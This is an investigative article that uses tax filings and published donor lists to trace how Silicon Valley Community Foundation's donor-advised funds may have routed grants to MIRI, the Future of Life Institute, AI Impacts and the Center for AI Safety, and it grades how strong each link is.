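# Silicon Valley Community Foundation grants to MIRI and other existential-risk groups: what public records show

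## How a donor-advised fund works and which records it leaves

Silicon Valley Community Foundation (SVCF) is a charity in Mountain View, California, that pays out billions of dollars a year, mostly on the advice of the donors who gave it the money. Some of its grants go to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and other existential-risk groups. These are nonprofits whose stated main purpose is to reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, from AI or other causes.

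MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For most of its history it did technical research on keeping very capable AI systems under control. It now works mainly to convince governments and the public that building superhuman AI could cause human extinction.

SVCF is far larger and has no particular interest in AI. It began in 2007 as a merger of two smaller charities with $1.7 billion in assets, according to InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center. Silicon Valley Community Foundation's *Return of Exempt Organization* for 2013 lists $318.6 million in grants. Its 2024 return, reproduced on the nonprofit-data site Siviq, lists $3.33 billion in grants and $12.3 billion in year-end assets. By 2016, more than four-fifths of its assets were in donor-advised funds.

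A donor-advised fund is an account owned by a public charity, called the sponsor. The donor gives up ownership of the money and afterwards recommends grants from it. Whoever makes the recommendations is called the adviser, and the donor can appoint someone else to this role under the definition that Congress enacted in 2006, which the Council on Foundations' *Legal Background on the Charitable Purpose of Donor-Advised Funds* quotes. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Donor-Advised Funds* points out that the account can have a generic name instead of the donor's, so long as the sponsor's books tie it to a particular donor's contributions.

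### One gift of $100,000

Suppose that in 2026 a software engineer wants to give $100,000 to a small AI-safety charity and does so through an account at SVCF that she names the Elm Fund.

She first transfers shares worth $100,000 to SVCF. She gets the tax deduction when she makes the transfer, even if the charity she has in mind receives nothing for years. To claim it, she needs a letter from SVCF acknowledging that it has exclusive legal control of the shares, according to ThinkAdvisor's *What is a donor advised fund* (2024). From 2026, under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025, donors who itemise can deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5% of their adjusted gross income. If her adjusted gross income is $1 million and she makes no other gifts, she can deduct $95,000. The same law created a small deduction for people who do not itemise, but gifts to donor-advised funds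 do not qualify for it.

Her name is on the letter and on her own tax return, and both are private. The public record of her gift is in SVCF's Form 990, the yearly information return that most US tax-exempt organisations file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and that anyone can read. Her gift is counted there as one contribution among many. For 2024, SVCF reported 203 contributions of publicly traded securities, worth $2.03 billion in total, without naming the donors.

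SVCF now owns the shares. Silicon Valley Community Foundation's *A Guide to Donor Advised Funds* calls the contribution irrevocable, and under the IRS definition legal control passes to the sponsor while the donor keeps only "advisory privileges". SVCF can sell the shares and credit the proceeds to the Elm Fund, where they may grow. SVCF's internal books record the fund's name and balance, but its public return includes the fund only in totals. On Schedule D of Form 990, a sponsor reports how many donor-advised funds it holds and the combined figures for what went into them, what came out and what they were worth at year-end.

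Some months later the engineer recommends that SVCF grant the $100,000 to the charity. Only SVCF's staff see the recommendation, which has her name on it, unless she publishes it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, keeps a donor-advised fund at SVCF and posts its recommendations online.

SVCF then checks the recommendation, approves it and pays the charity. The check matters because the Pension Protection Act of 2006 put a 20% tax on sponsors that use such funds to pay individuals or for non-charitable purposes, and a 125% tax on any benefit, beyond an incidental one, that an adviser receives from a grant. A grant to an ordinary public charity for its ordinary work raises neither problem.

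How much the charity learns about the donor depends on the adviser. Sponsors normally name the fund in the award letter. CFSWVA's *Donor Advised Fund Handbook* (2023), from a community foundation in western Virginia, promises to leave out the donor's name, the fund's name or both on request, and the San Francisco Foundation lets advisers include or omit the fund's name each time they recommend a grant. If SVCF works the same way, the charity might receive a letter naming the engineer, a letter naming only the Elm Fund, or a payment from SVCF with no further explanation. These letters are not public, but recipients can disclose their contents, so recipients' own donor lists are important evidence.

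### What the two tax returns disclose

The payment now belongs in two Form 990s, SVCF's and the charity's.

SVCF lists it on Schedule I, the part of the form for grants to US recipients. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024) require a line for each organisation that received more than $5,000 in total during the tax year, with its legal name, address, tax number, amount and purpose. There is no column for the fund or the adviser. The amount is a yearly total, so if two other SVCF funds gave the same charity $40,000 and $3,000 that year, the entry would read $143,000, and a reader could not tell three advisers from one. (Filers sometimes print several lines for one recipient. NPact's *Why are some grants listed separately on the IRS 990 Grantee Schedule?*, a help page for grantmaking software, traces this to the rule that each grant needs a purpose.)

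The instructions for the purpose column tell filers not to use general terms such as "educational" or "scientific". Most of SVCF's entries for 2024, as Siviq reproduces them, are still terms like "Education", "Sciences" or "General Nonprofit Support", which reveal almost nothing about what an adviser had in mind.

Grants can also be reported before they are paid. A charity that uses accrual accounting reports a multi-year grant at its present value in the year it makes the commitment. At the end of 2024, SVCF had $1.73 billion in grants payable, which it had recorded but not yet paid. Some amounts are therefore likely to appear in different years in SVCF's list and a recipient's accounts. The lists also come out late. With the usual extension, a return for 2026 is due in November 2027.

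SVCF reports foreign grants on Schedule F, not Schedule I, along with grants to US organisations that are meant for a designated foreign one. It reported $160.1 million in foreign grants for 2024, and its regional summary shows $99.5 million of grantmaking in Europe. The European figure could include a grant to a British existential-risk group that isn't named anywhere.

The charity reports its large contributors on Schedule B. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) set the basic threshold at $5,000 a year, but a charity with broad public support can use a higher one and list only contributors who gave more than 2% of its total contributions. In the IRS's example, a charity that raised $700,000 has a cut-off of $14,000, so it would list the engineer's $100,000. A charity that raised $5 million or more would not have to, because its cut-off would be at least $100,000.

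When the gift does appear, the charity gives the IRS the contributor's name and address but can withhold both from the public copy. The amount stays visible unless it would clearly identify the contributor. The IRS has authority to disclose contributors' names only for private foundations, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

Even an unredacted Schedule B from the charity would probably not list the engineer. The money belonged to SVCF when it moved, so the charity would ordinarily list SVCF as the contributor. She could in theory appear on SVCF's own Schedule B. But if SVCF uses the higher reporting threshold, 2% of contributions, her name is not on the IRS's copy either, since SVCF received $3.13 billion in contributions in 2024 and 2% of that is about $63 million.

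Both sets of IRS instructions are current and apply to tax year 2024 and later years until the IRS replaces them. The IRS has since circulated draft *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2026). The announced change concerns contributions to Trump accounts, a new kind of savings account for children.

### Why SVCF's name says little about who chose

Legally, SVCF makes the grant and could refuse to. According to IRS testimony on charitable-giving abuses, the charity in a legitimate donor-advised fund must have the right to disregard the donor's advice. But sponsors mostly use this right to screen out ineligible grants, and they do not look for a better charity than the one the adviser picked.

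SVCF staff choose the recipients in some grant programmes, but these are mostly local and make up a small share of its grantmaking. The 2024 return describes a programme for Santa Clara and San Mateo counties focused on economic security, housing and early childhood education. It also reports a little over $3 million in Community Action Grants, roughly 0.1% of everything SVCF granted that year. MIRI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, is outside both counties and does not work on these issues. SVCF also houses initiatives with their own directors, such as the California Black Freedom Fund, so a grant's listing on Schedule I is not proof that it came from a donor-advised fund. For a grant to MIRI, though, a donor-advised fund is by far the most likely source.

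Money can also pass through more than one sponsor. The largest grant on SVCF's 2024 list, $1.59 billion or nearly half the total, went to National Philanthropic Trust, another sponsor of donor-advised funds. Grantable's *Silicon Valley Community Foundation* counts $925.6 million going the other way, from National Philanthropic Trust to SVCF, between 2022 and 2024. If an adviser moves an account from one sponsor to another and then recommends a grant, only the second sponsor's return will list the grant to the charity.

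### The dispute over anonymity and payout

Critics of donor-advised funds usually compare them with private foundations, the other common vehicle for wealthy donors. A private foundation must publish its contributors' names and individual grants, and distribute roughly 5% of its assets each year. A donor who uses a donor-advised fund gets the tax deduction immediately without having to publish names or grants, and federal law sets no minimum payout or deadline for emptying the fund.

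SVCF has been a target of both complaints. Under Emmett Carson, its chief executive until 2018, it published a database of grants from its donor-advised funds. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation posts donor advised fund data to quell criticism*, Al Cantor, a nonprofit consultant and long-standing sceptic, told a newspaper that SVCF was still not revealing which funds made which grants, or how many funds were essentially inactive. Carson replied that critics had yet to identify a donor-advised fund that broke the law, but Cantor was objecting to what the law allows.

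The figures favor SVCF's side of the argument about payout, at least in aggregate. The table compares its total spending with the assets it held at the start of each year, using the tax returns on ProPublica's *Silicon Valley Community Foundation* page and, for 2024, Siviq's copy. Spending includes overheads, but grants made up 98% of it in 2024.

| Year | Assets at start of year | Spending in the year | Share |
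|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $8.0 billion | $1.5 billion | 18% |
| 2020 | $9.3 billion | $2.8 billion | 30% |
| 2021 | $10.8 billion | $2.7 billion | 25% |
| 2022 | $14.5 billion | $4.2 billion | 29% |
| 2023 | $11.0 billion | $5.2 billion | 47% |
| 2024 | $10.4 billion | $3.4 billion | 33% |

These rates are far above 5%, but they somewhat overstate SVCF's giving, because a transfer to another sponsor counts as a grant even though the money may sit in a new account. Without the payment to National Philanthropic Trust, SVCF's grants in 2024 come to about 17% of its opening assets, still more than three times what a private foundation must distribute. The averages leave Cantor's question about inactive funds open, since a few very active accounts could produce the same totals as thousands of moderately active ones. SVCF's present chief executive, Nicole Taylor, gave a partial answer in an interview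 published as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Where Tech, Politics and Giving Meet* (2024), where she described a policy of moving money out of funds that make no grants for two years.

Donors may want anonymity to avoid a flood of requests, keep family wealth private, or support an unpopular cause without becoming a target. The Associated Press's *Where tech, politics & giving meet* notes that SVCF does not comment on specific donors or donations. Defenders can add that if the engineer had sent her $100,000 directly to the charity, the public copy of Schedule B would also have hidden her name. Giving through the Elm Fund also lets her hide her name from the charity itself, and it creates a public record that names SVCF in her place.

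That second effect seems to me the stronger reason to complain, because a reader can mistake the sponsor for the source of the money.

Neither Congress nor the IRS has so far required sponsors to publish advisers' names or pay out a minimum each year. The Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act, a 2021 Senate bill, would have made the full tax benefits depend on paying the money out within a set time, but it did not pass. In November 2023 the IRS proposed rules that define a donor-advised fund and cover the taxes on improper grants. Those rules would not impose either requirement, even if they took full effect.

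## What MIRI and other recipients disclose about their donors

MIRI publishes a list of its larger donors, *Top Contributors*, and SVCF is not on it. The latest version is dated 30 April 2026. The list includes only donors who have given at least $5,000 in total and want to be named. Fewer than 200 of the 4,813 contributors MIRI counts in its history are on it.

Several of the largest donors listed are organisations that pass on other people's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants for donors to make, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype who is also listed separately. Open Philanthropy is a large grantmaker, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) are nonprofits that make grants to other groups. The table compares their 2026 totals with those in the November 2021 version of the list.

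| Contributor | November 2021 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $14,758,050 | $15,925,143 | +$1,167,093 |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | $5,411,216 | $5,411,216 | none |
| SFF | no line | $3,372,000 | +$3,372,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,085,447 | $1,631,447 | +$546,000 |
| BERI | $1,101,000 | $1,101,000 | none |
| EA Funds Long-Term Future Fund | $678,994 | $788,994 | +$110,000 |
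| FLI | $250,252 | $412,252 | +$162,000 |

These are lifetime totals, and they include what MIRI calls "matching funds leveraged". In a matching challenge, a large donor promises to add a dollar for every dollar that others give. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists one from the winter of 2010–11, in which Tallinn and Edwin Evans, who now sits on MIRI's board, matched up to $125,000 in donations. If a supporter gave $5,000 during the challenge and MIRI credited her with the match, her line would show $10,000. The matched $5,000 might also be counted in Tallinn's or Evans's total, and so appear on the list twice. MIRI does not explain how it handles this, so adding up the lines will not give its income.

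### Why SVCF has no line

The entries in MIRI's donor list mostly credit the person or programme that chose to support MIRI, regardless of who legally made the payment. MIRI does not publish a rule for deciding whom to credit.

The clearest case is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which calls itself a "virtual fund" that helps donors decide where to give. The grants it recommends go through its fund at SVCF, occasionally through other donor-advised funds, and in some cases through a separate entity it calls SFC. The $3,372,000 that MIRI lists under SFF therefore came from other bodies, very likely including SVCF. But this figure is not SVCF's total giving to MIRI, because some of the money may have come by the other routes, and SVCF may also have paid MIRI on the advice of people unconnected to SFF.

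Open Philanthropy's line supports the same conclusion. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page describes Open Philanthropy as a joint initiative with the foundation Good Ventures, yet Good Ventures has no line on the contributor list. National Philanthropic Trust, the other big sponsor that exchanges large sums with SVCF, has no line either.

The list also includes only donors who want recognition. If the engineer with the Elm Fund gave MIRI $100,000 through SVCF and asked for no credit, neither her name nor SVCF's would be on it.

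The transparency page has a separate list of donors who have given at least $500,000. Three of its twelve entries are for anonymous cryptocurrency investors. SVCF is missing here too, but so is SFF, which has given more than six times the threshold. The list includes a gift from 2026, so its age does not explain SFF's absence. A name's absence from either page is therefore weak evidence that the donor gave nothing.

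Tallinn's own line therefore understates his support. SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI, which had received the money from Tallinn, so some of his money has probably reached MIRI under SFF's name or BERI's. Adding the three lines together would not give his total, however, because other donors also use SFF's recommendations.

### How much of the SFF line is new money

MIRI's *Top Contributors* page in October 2025 had the same last-updated date, 13 November 2021, as a copy from July 2024, and the same amounts on every line. Only the count of contributors at the top had changed, from 4,473 to 4,596. The "2025" figure for Tallinn was therefore already about four years old, and SFF's increase from nothing to $3.4 million on the 2026 list is a change between 2021 and 2026, not within a few months.

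Even over that longer period, the new line may not be all new money. SFF existed for two years before the 2021 list came out, and MIRI could have credited early SFF grants to Tallinn or another donor, or left them off. No line fell by more than about $8,500 between the two versions, which is evidence against a simple transfer from one listed line to another. But the published totals are also consistent with Tallinn's line losing some old SFF grants and gaining larger new gifts.

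The eight lines for SFF, Open Philanthropy, Tallinn, FLI, the Long-Term Future Fund and three other individuals account for most of the growth, rising by a combined $5.69 million. MIRI's total income from contributions and grants in 2022 through 2025 was also $5.69 million, which would leave nothing for everyone else who gave in those four years. So part of the growth has another explanation. It could be gifts from the last weeks of 2021 or the first months of 2026, pledges that MIRI had already booked as income, older gifts that it newly credited, or matching funds that it counted twice. SFF's pledge to match donations to MIRI in 2025 makes double counting plausible.

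### What MIRI's income says about the size of SVCF's grants

The contributor list has no dates, but MIRI's tax returns show how much it received each year from all donors combined, which is the most SVCF could have given that year.

The figures through 2024 are from MIRI's Form 990s, as reproduced on ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page. The 2025 figure is the sum of $1,471,502 in contributions and $818,454 in grants and contracts, both from MIRI's *Financial Statements* for that year. Adding the same two items for 2024 gives a total within a dollar of the Form 990 figure.

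| Year | Contributions from all donors |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.58 million |
| 2016 | $2.28 million |
| 2017 | $5.85 million |
| 2018 | $5.52 million |
| 2019 | $4.55 million |
| 2020 | $7.63 million |
| 2021 | $25.77 million |
| 2022 | $1.60 million |
| 2023 | $1.20 million |
| 2024 | $0.60 million |
| 2025 | $2.29 million |

From 2010 to 2014, the yearly total was between $0.66 million and $1.33 million.

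Some of these ceilings are much more useful than others. SVCF can have given MIRI at most $595,907 in 2024, and in practice less, since other people gave too. The 2021 ceiling is so high that it rules out almost nothing. The yearly limits are also inexact because MIRI and SVCF may record the same grant in different years. A total over several years is more reliable, and MIRI received $3.4 million in contributions from 2022 through 2024.

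The ceiling for 2021 could be lower. On Schedule A of its 2024 return, where a charity shows that it has broad public support, MIRI counts only $5,307,865 for 2021. Charities are supposed to leave out "unusual grants", which are large, unexpected gifts that would distort the calculation, so about $20.5 million of the 2021 total was apparently in this category. An anonymous Ethereum investor gave to MIRI that year, according to the transparency page. That gift probably accounts for much of the $20.5 million. If none of the unusual grants came through SVCF, its ceiling for 2021 drops to $5.3 million.

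Some of the money MIRI receives is for AI Impacts, a project that studies the likely course and effects of AI. AI Impacts uses MIRI as its receiving charity, the legal entity that takes in a grant on a project's behalf. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $112,000 from Tallinn and $239,000 from Dustin Moskovitz for AI Impacts, both payable to MIRI. MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025), which cover 2024, show $310,000 in new grants restricted to particular purposes, more than half of its contributions in what was a lean year. AI Impacts was the only named project with restricted money left at the end of 2024, so much of the $310,000 was probably for it. An SVCF grant listed under "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" could therefore be a grant to AI Impacts.

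### Whether MIRI's official filings name SVCF

MIRI names no donors in its audited statements for 2024 or 2025. The statements separate "grants and contracts" from "contributions", but don't show which heading would include a payment from a donor-advised fund. MIRI also doesn't have to name donors in the public copy of its Schedule B.

Schedule A offers an indirect clue about MIRI's donors because its calculation of public support treats types of donor differently. Gifts from a private donor count only up to 2% of the charity's total support over five years, or about $361,000 per donor for MIRI in 2020–2024. Gifts from publicly supported charities, such as SVCF, count in full. Of the $16.3 million in contributions included in the calculation, $11.9 million counted as public support.

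Private donors alone could have produced the $11.9 million only if 33 of them had each given $361,000 or more, or if many more had given smaller amounts. MIRI's 2026 list has only 14 entries that large for its whole history, and several are for charities or grant programmes. A good part of the money therefore probably came through publicly supported charities. SVCF is a natural candidate, but BERI and other sponsors of donor-advised funds would count in the same way, and the schedule has no column for names.

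### Other existential-risk groups

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which appears on MIRI's list with $412,252, does not name SVCF among its donors either. Its *Finances* page mentions Elon Musk, who paid for its first grant programme, along with Buterin, Tallinn and a newer donor, Erik Otto. FLI reports 2024 income of $85,000 from individual and new donors and spending of about $17 million. It covered the difference from its endowment, which came partly from Buterin's 2021 gift.

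Future of Life Institute's audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 identify the Lightcone Foundation as the legal payer of $45,197,838, more than 99% of FLI's revenue. The notes name the foundation because FLI's executive director sits on its board, which makes the two organisations related parties. An unrelated sponsor such as SVCF would not be named for that reason. SVCF could have given FLI at most $36,821 that year, the total contributed by everyone other than the Lightcone Foundation.

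SVCF may have been a more important source in earlier years. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* profile lists it among FLI's funders but gives no amount or year. Grantable's *Future of Life Institute* page, which draws on IRS filings, shows that FLI also gave SVCF about $2.5 million in 2024, FLI's largest grant that year. The money might have gone into a donor-advised fund or supported one of SVCF's own programmes, but the entry doesn't show which.

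AI Impacts credits its donors much as MIRI does. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) thanked FLI for a grant of $49,310 and explained that it was part of a contest funded with about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy. This is an unusually full account of a grant's origins for a small project.

MIRI and FLI do not name SVCF in any of these disclosures. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* page, which draws on funders' filings, lists a 2023 payment of $1,455,200 from SVCF to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on AI risk. The stated purpose is "Sciences". SVCF's payments for 2023 and 2024 total about $2.5 million, which makes it the Center's second-largest funder in those filings, after Good Ventures with $9.2 million.

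## Who recommended the grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is the clearest case of an adviser that uses SVCF and supports MIRI. SFF makes grants through its own fund at SVCF and occasionally through other donor-advised funds. It also uses a sister organisation, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), for grants from its Initiative Committee and a few others. A grant on SFF's public list may therefore not have gone through SVCF.

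### How SFF reaches a recommendation

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) holds funding rounds in which charities and projects apply for money. It calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". A panel of recommenders estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. The funder, the donor whose money is being granted, makes a similar estimate of how much to entrust to each recommender. In the 2023 version, as SFF described it, an algorithm then let each recommender in turn allot some money to the applicants they rated highest. The recommenders discussed the result and revised their estimates, and the funders could change the final amounts.

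This method favours applicants one recommender loves over those everybody mildly likes, and MIRI seems to have benefited. In 2024 and 2025 SFF divided its recommenders into a Main Track of six people and two smaller tracks, Freedom and Fairness, of three people each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) credits the Freedom Track with all of MIRI's $54,000 that year. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) credits the same track with $1,561,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000. Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz were on the Freedom Track in both years, and the third member chose to stay anonymous. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were also recommenders in 2025, but on the Main Track, which contributed the remaining $46,000.

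The recommenders advise the funder, who makes the decision. Tallinn has been the main funder throughout. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, took part in 2020 and 2021, and FLI paid for some grants in 2023 and 2024. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined Tallinn for the 2026 main round. SFF expects to distribute $63.64 million in that round, compared with its earlier estimate of $14 million to $28 million.

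### What SFF recommended for MIRI

The table lists every SFF recommendation with MIRI as the receiving charity. AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program are separate projects that MIRI hosts. MIRI shared the 2024 and 2025 Eisenstat grants with Ashgro, another charity that receives money for projects.

| Round | MIRI's own work | AI Impacts | Eisenstat Research Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | | $70,000 | |
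| Early 2020 | $340,000 | $60,000 | |
| Late 2020 | $543,000 | | |
| Early 2021 | | $303,000 | |
| Late 2022 | | $546,000 | |
| Late 2023 | | $341,000 | |
| 2024 | $54,000 | | $103,000 (shared) |
| 2025 | $1,607,000 | | $593,000 (half to Ashgro) |
| 2026 | | $351,000 | $500,000 |
| Total | $2,544,000 | $1,671,000 | $1,196,000 |

SFF recommended no grants for MIRI's own work between 2021 and 2023, so any grant SVCF paid to MIRI on SFF's advice in 2022 or 2023 was very likely for AI Impacts, even though SVCF's return would list only MIRI.

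SFF warns that some of these recommendations may never become grants. It lists the largest, $1,607,000 in 2025, entirely as a matching pledge, under which Tallinn would add a dollar for each dollar that MIRI raised from others by 31 December 2025. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1,802,437 from donors, enough to claim the full match.

MIRI probably recorded most of that match after 2025. Its income from all donors that year was $2.29 million. If that includes the $1.8 million from the fundraiser, less than $0.5 million is left for the match and all other donations. If SVCF paid the match, its return for 2026, due in November 2027, may be the first to show most of the payment.

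### How the recommendations compare with MIRI's donor list

MIRI credits SFF with $3,372,000, which is $828,000 more than SFF recommended for MIRI's own work. The difference is almost certainly money for hosted projects. Between the 2021 and 2026 versions of MIRI's donor list, the amount listed for Tallinn rose by exactly $546,000, the size of his 2022 grant to AI Impacts. The amount listed for FLI rose by exactly $162,000, its share of the 2023 grant to AI Impacts.

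From 2019 to 2025, recommendations payable to MIRI from Tallinn or from SFF's own fund total $3,908,000, counting half of each shared Eisenstat grant. Subtracting the $546,000 that MIRI apparently credited to Tallinn leaves $3,362,000, which is $10,000 less than the SFF line. SFF advanced the Eisenstat programme $20,000 in 2024 and another $20,000 in 2025. If one of those advances went entirely to MIRI instead of being split with Ashgro, the two figures would match exactly.

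If this reconstruction is right, $1,174,000 of the SFF line comes from rounds before MIRI's November 2021 list, which had no line for SFF. About a third of SFF's apparent growth since then would be older money that MIRI credited late. The late credit and a match that arrived mostly in 2026 would together explain much of why the totals on MIRI's list grew faster than its income seems to allow.

Another near-match is harder to interpret. SFF lists $1,084,000 from Tallinn payable to MIRI in 2020 and early 2021, and MIRI's 2021 list shows $1,085,447 from him. Perhaps MIRI first credited those grants to Tallinn and now counts them under SFF as well. But he had been helping MIRI since its 2010–11 matching challenge, so MIRI's figure should include older gifts, and the similarity may be a coincidence.

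### Which of these grants went through SVCF

SVCF's return has no column for the fund or the adviser, so it can't confirm any of this on its own. The best evidence is how SFF labelled its grants. Through 2020, SFF listed the source of some as "SFF DAF" (its donor-advised fund) and of others as Tallinn or McCaleb. The "SFF DAF" grants total about $2.9 million, including $20,000 for MIRI and $70,000 for AI Impacts.

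They also include $253,000 for FLI over three rounds in 2019 and 2020. InfluenceWatch lists SVCF as a funder of FLI without giving an amount or year, and these grants are a likely basis for that claim.

The same labels are evidence against a link between SFF's fund and Tallinn's 2020 grants to MIRI. In that year's first round, SFF listed $20,000 for MIRI from its own fund and, separately, $280,000 from Tallinn. Tallinn may have used another account, at SVCF or elsewhere, or paid MIRI directly.

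SFF stopped using the "SFF DAF" label after 2020, but its announcement for late 2023 lists Tallinn's money "via SFF" separately from his money "via SFC". The $179,000 for AI Impacts is listed as "via SFF", which probably means the fund at SVCF, because SFF says it uses other sponsors occasionally.

The table grades the link to SVCF for each group of grants. "Stated" means SFF named its own fund as the source. "Probable" means SFF's description of its usual route points to that fund. "Unsupported" means nothing published points to SVCF in particular.

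| Recommendation | Amount | Link to SVCF |
|---|---|---|
| SFF's fund to MIRI and AI Impacts, 2019–20 | $90,000 | Stated |
| SFF's fund to FLI, 2019–20 | $253,000 | Stated |
| Tallinn to AI Impacts, 2023 | $179,000 | Probable |
| Tallinn to MIRI's own work, 2024–25 | $1,661,000 | Probable |
| Tallinn to MIRI and AI Impacts, 2020–21 | $1,084,000 | Unsupported |
| McCaleb to MIRI and AI Impacts, 2020–21 | $142,000 | Unsupported |
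| Tallinn to AI Impacts, 2022 | $546,000 | Unsupported |

The 2022 grant is a borderline case because it came through the same S-Process as the later ones, but SFF did not publish how the money was routed. MIRI seems to have credited the grant to Tallinn personally, so the payment may have arrived under his name rather than SFF's.

### Matching by amount: the Center for AI Safety

When SFF doesn't name a route, looking for the grant amount in SVCF's return can easily lead to a wrong conclusion, as the Center for AI Safety's case shows.

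For 2024, SVCF reported giving $1,050,540 to the Center. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page lists a $1,000,000 general support grant from Tallinn to the Center that year. The two amounts differ by about 5%. The committee is a small group that includes Tallinn, two SFF advisers and a few anonymous voters, and it approaches recipients itself instead of taking applications.

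But SFF says it processes Initiative Committee grants through SFC. If it did so here, SVCF was not involved in the $1,000,000 grant, and SVCF's own $1,050,540 came from another source.

A closer match comes from SFF's 2024 round, which recommended $1,146,000 for the Center. The Main Track contributed $1,050,000 of that, only $540 away from SVCF's total. But there is no obvious reason to pay one track's share separately, and the full recommendation is about $95,000 more than SVCF's total. A third possibility is the committee's $1,000,000 plus a $50,000 advance that the Center received before the 2024 round ended. That also comes to $1,050,000, but SVCF would have had to pay a grant that SFF says it normally sends another way.

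Two of these explanations are off by the same $540, and they can't both be right. SFF's list has so many amounts that some combination will usually come close to a given total. SVCF's entry is also a yearly sum, so it could combine an SFF grant with gifts from other funds. The link between the $1,000,000 grant and SVCF is unsupported.

Combining 2023 and 2024 gives a firmer result. SVCF reported giving the Center $1,455,200 for 2023, bringing the two-year total to $2,505,740. SFF recommended $2,099,000 for the Center in its rounds in those years. Even if SVCF paid all of that within the two years, it paid about $407,000 more than SFF recommended in those rounds. Either another adviser supported the Center through SVCF, or SVCF paid some money that SFF lists under the Initiative Committee or doesn't list at all.

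### The rest of the 2024 round

The other 2024 recommendations are hard to test in the same way because most of the money had not been paid when SFF announced them late in the year. SFF had paid $3.99 million of the $19.01 million through what it calls speculation grants, which are advances to applicants before a round ends. Much of the remaining $15.02 million could belong in SVCF's return for 2025.

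SFF had already distributed $40,000 to MIRI and had $14,000 left to pay. SVCF's return for 2024 might therefore include $40,000 or $54,000 from this recommendation, along with part of the $103,000 for the Eisenstat programme and anything other advisers gave. A total of $90,000, for example, would be consistent with several of these combinations and would not show which one was correct.

Grants where the advance was larger than the eventual recommendation are a cleaner test, because SFF paid nothing beyond the advance. Examples are $210,000 to the Effective Institutions Project and $260,000 to the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute. Finding both amounts in SVCF's 2024 list would be good evidence that SFF sent that year's advances through SVCF. One match would be weaker evidence, since donors often give round sums.

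Grants to foreign recipients don't help identify who recommended the grants, because SVCF would report them on Schedule F, where recipients' names don't appear. This would apply to a grant like the $480,000 that SFF advanced to a laboratory at the Australian National University.

The grants to US charities in the round probably went through SVCF. This inference is graded "probable" because it is based on SFF's account of how it works. A similar amount in SVCF's tax return is not enough to raise the grade to "stated".

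### Open Philanthropy and Dustin Moskovitz

Open Philanthropy is the largest donor on MIRI's list, so it is a natural candidate for having recommended any large SVCF grant. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* reports that it is now called Coefficient Giving, although MIRI still uses the old name.

Open Philanthropy's grants database includes $2,652,500 to MIRI over two years for general support, and $150,000 for a project to retrain people for work on AI safety. In both entries, Open Philanthropy writes that it "recommended" the grant. Advisers to donor-advised funds also "recommend" grants, but the word doesn't show that Open Philanthropy used such a fund here. It has long worked with the foundation Good Ventures, which can pay for a recommended grant itself. In the filings Grantable compiles, Good Ventures appears under its own name as the largest funder of the Center for AI Safety.

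Good Ventures is a private foundation, so its tax returns could settle whether it or SVCF paid MIRI. An entry for $2,652,500 to MIRI, or for two instalments that add up to it, would all but rule out SVCF as the payer. An SVCF entry of the same size would be weak evidence unless the grant was missing from Good Ventures' list. The idea that Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI went through SVCF is currently unsupported.

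Moskovitz, whose fortune is behind Good Ventures, has also given to MIRI in his own name. In its fundraiser announcement, MIRI reports a $10 million donation from him in early 2026 and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, but does not say which person or institution sent either payment. The Associated Press notes that SVCF's clients include Facebook alumni besides Mark Zuckerberg, but it does not name Moskovitz. The fact that he also worked at Facebook is not evidence about a particular grant.

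### The Future of Life Institute

FLI has been connected to SVCF as a recipient, through SFF's fund, and as a donor. In 2024 it paid SVCF $2,470,096.

FLI may have paid SVCF to cover its share of SFF's rounds. In late 2023 FLI funded four grants worth $1,548,000 in total: $769,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, $365,000 for The Future Society, $252,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab and $162,000 for AI Impacts. It funded five more, worth $1,000,000 in total, in a 2024 round on hardware for governing AI chips. The nine grants come to $2,548,000, about 3% more than FLI paid SVCF.

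If FLI put the money into a fund at SVCF and SVCF then paid the nine recipients, the $162,000 for AI Impacts would be an SVCF grant to MIRI funded by FLI. But the evidence is again a similarity between two totals, no stronger than the first match for the Center for AI Safety. FLI might just as well have paid the nine recipients itself and given money to SVCF for something else.

This explanation can be checked against FLI's Schedule I. SFF names Founders Pledge as the receiving charity for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. If FLI reported a $769,000 grant to Founders Pledge, it paid that grant directly, and the explanation is wrong for the largest of the nine grants.

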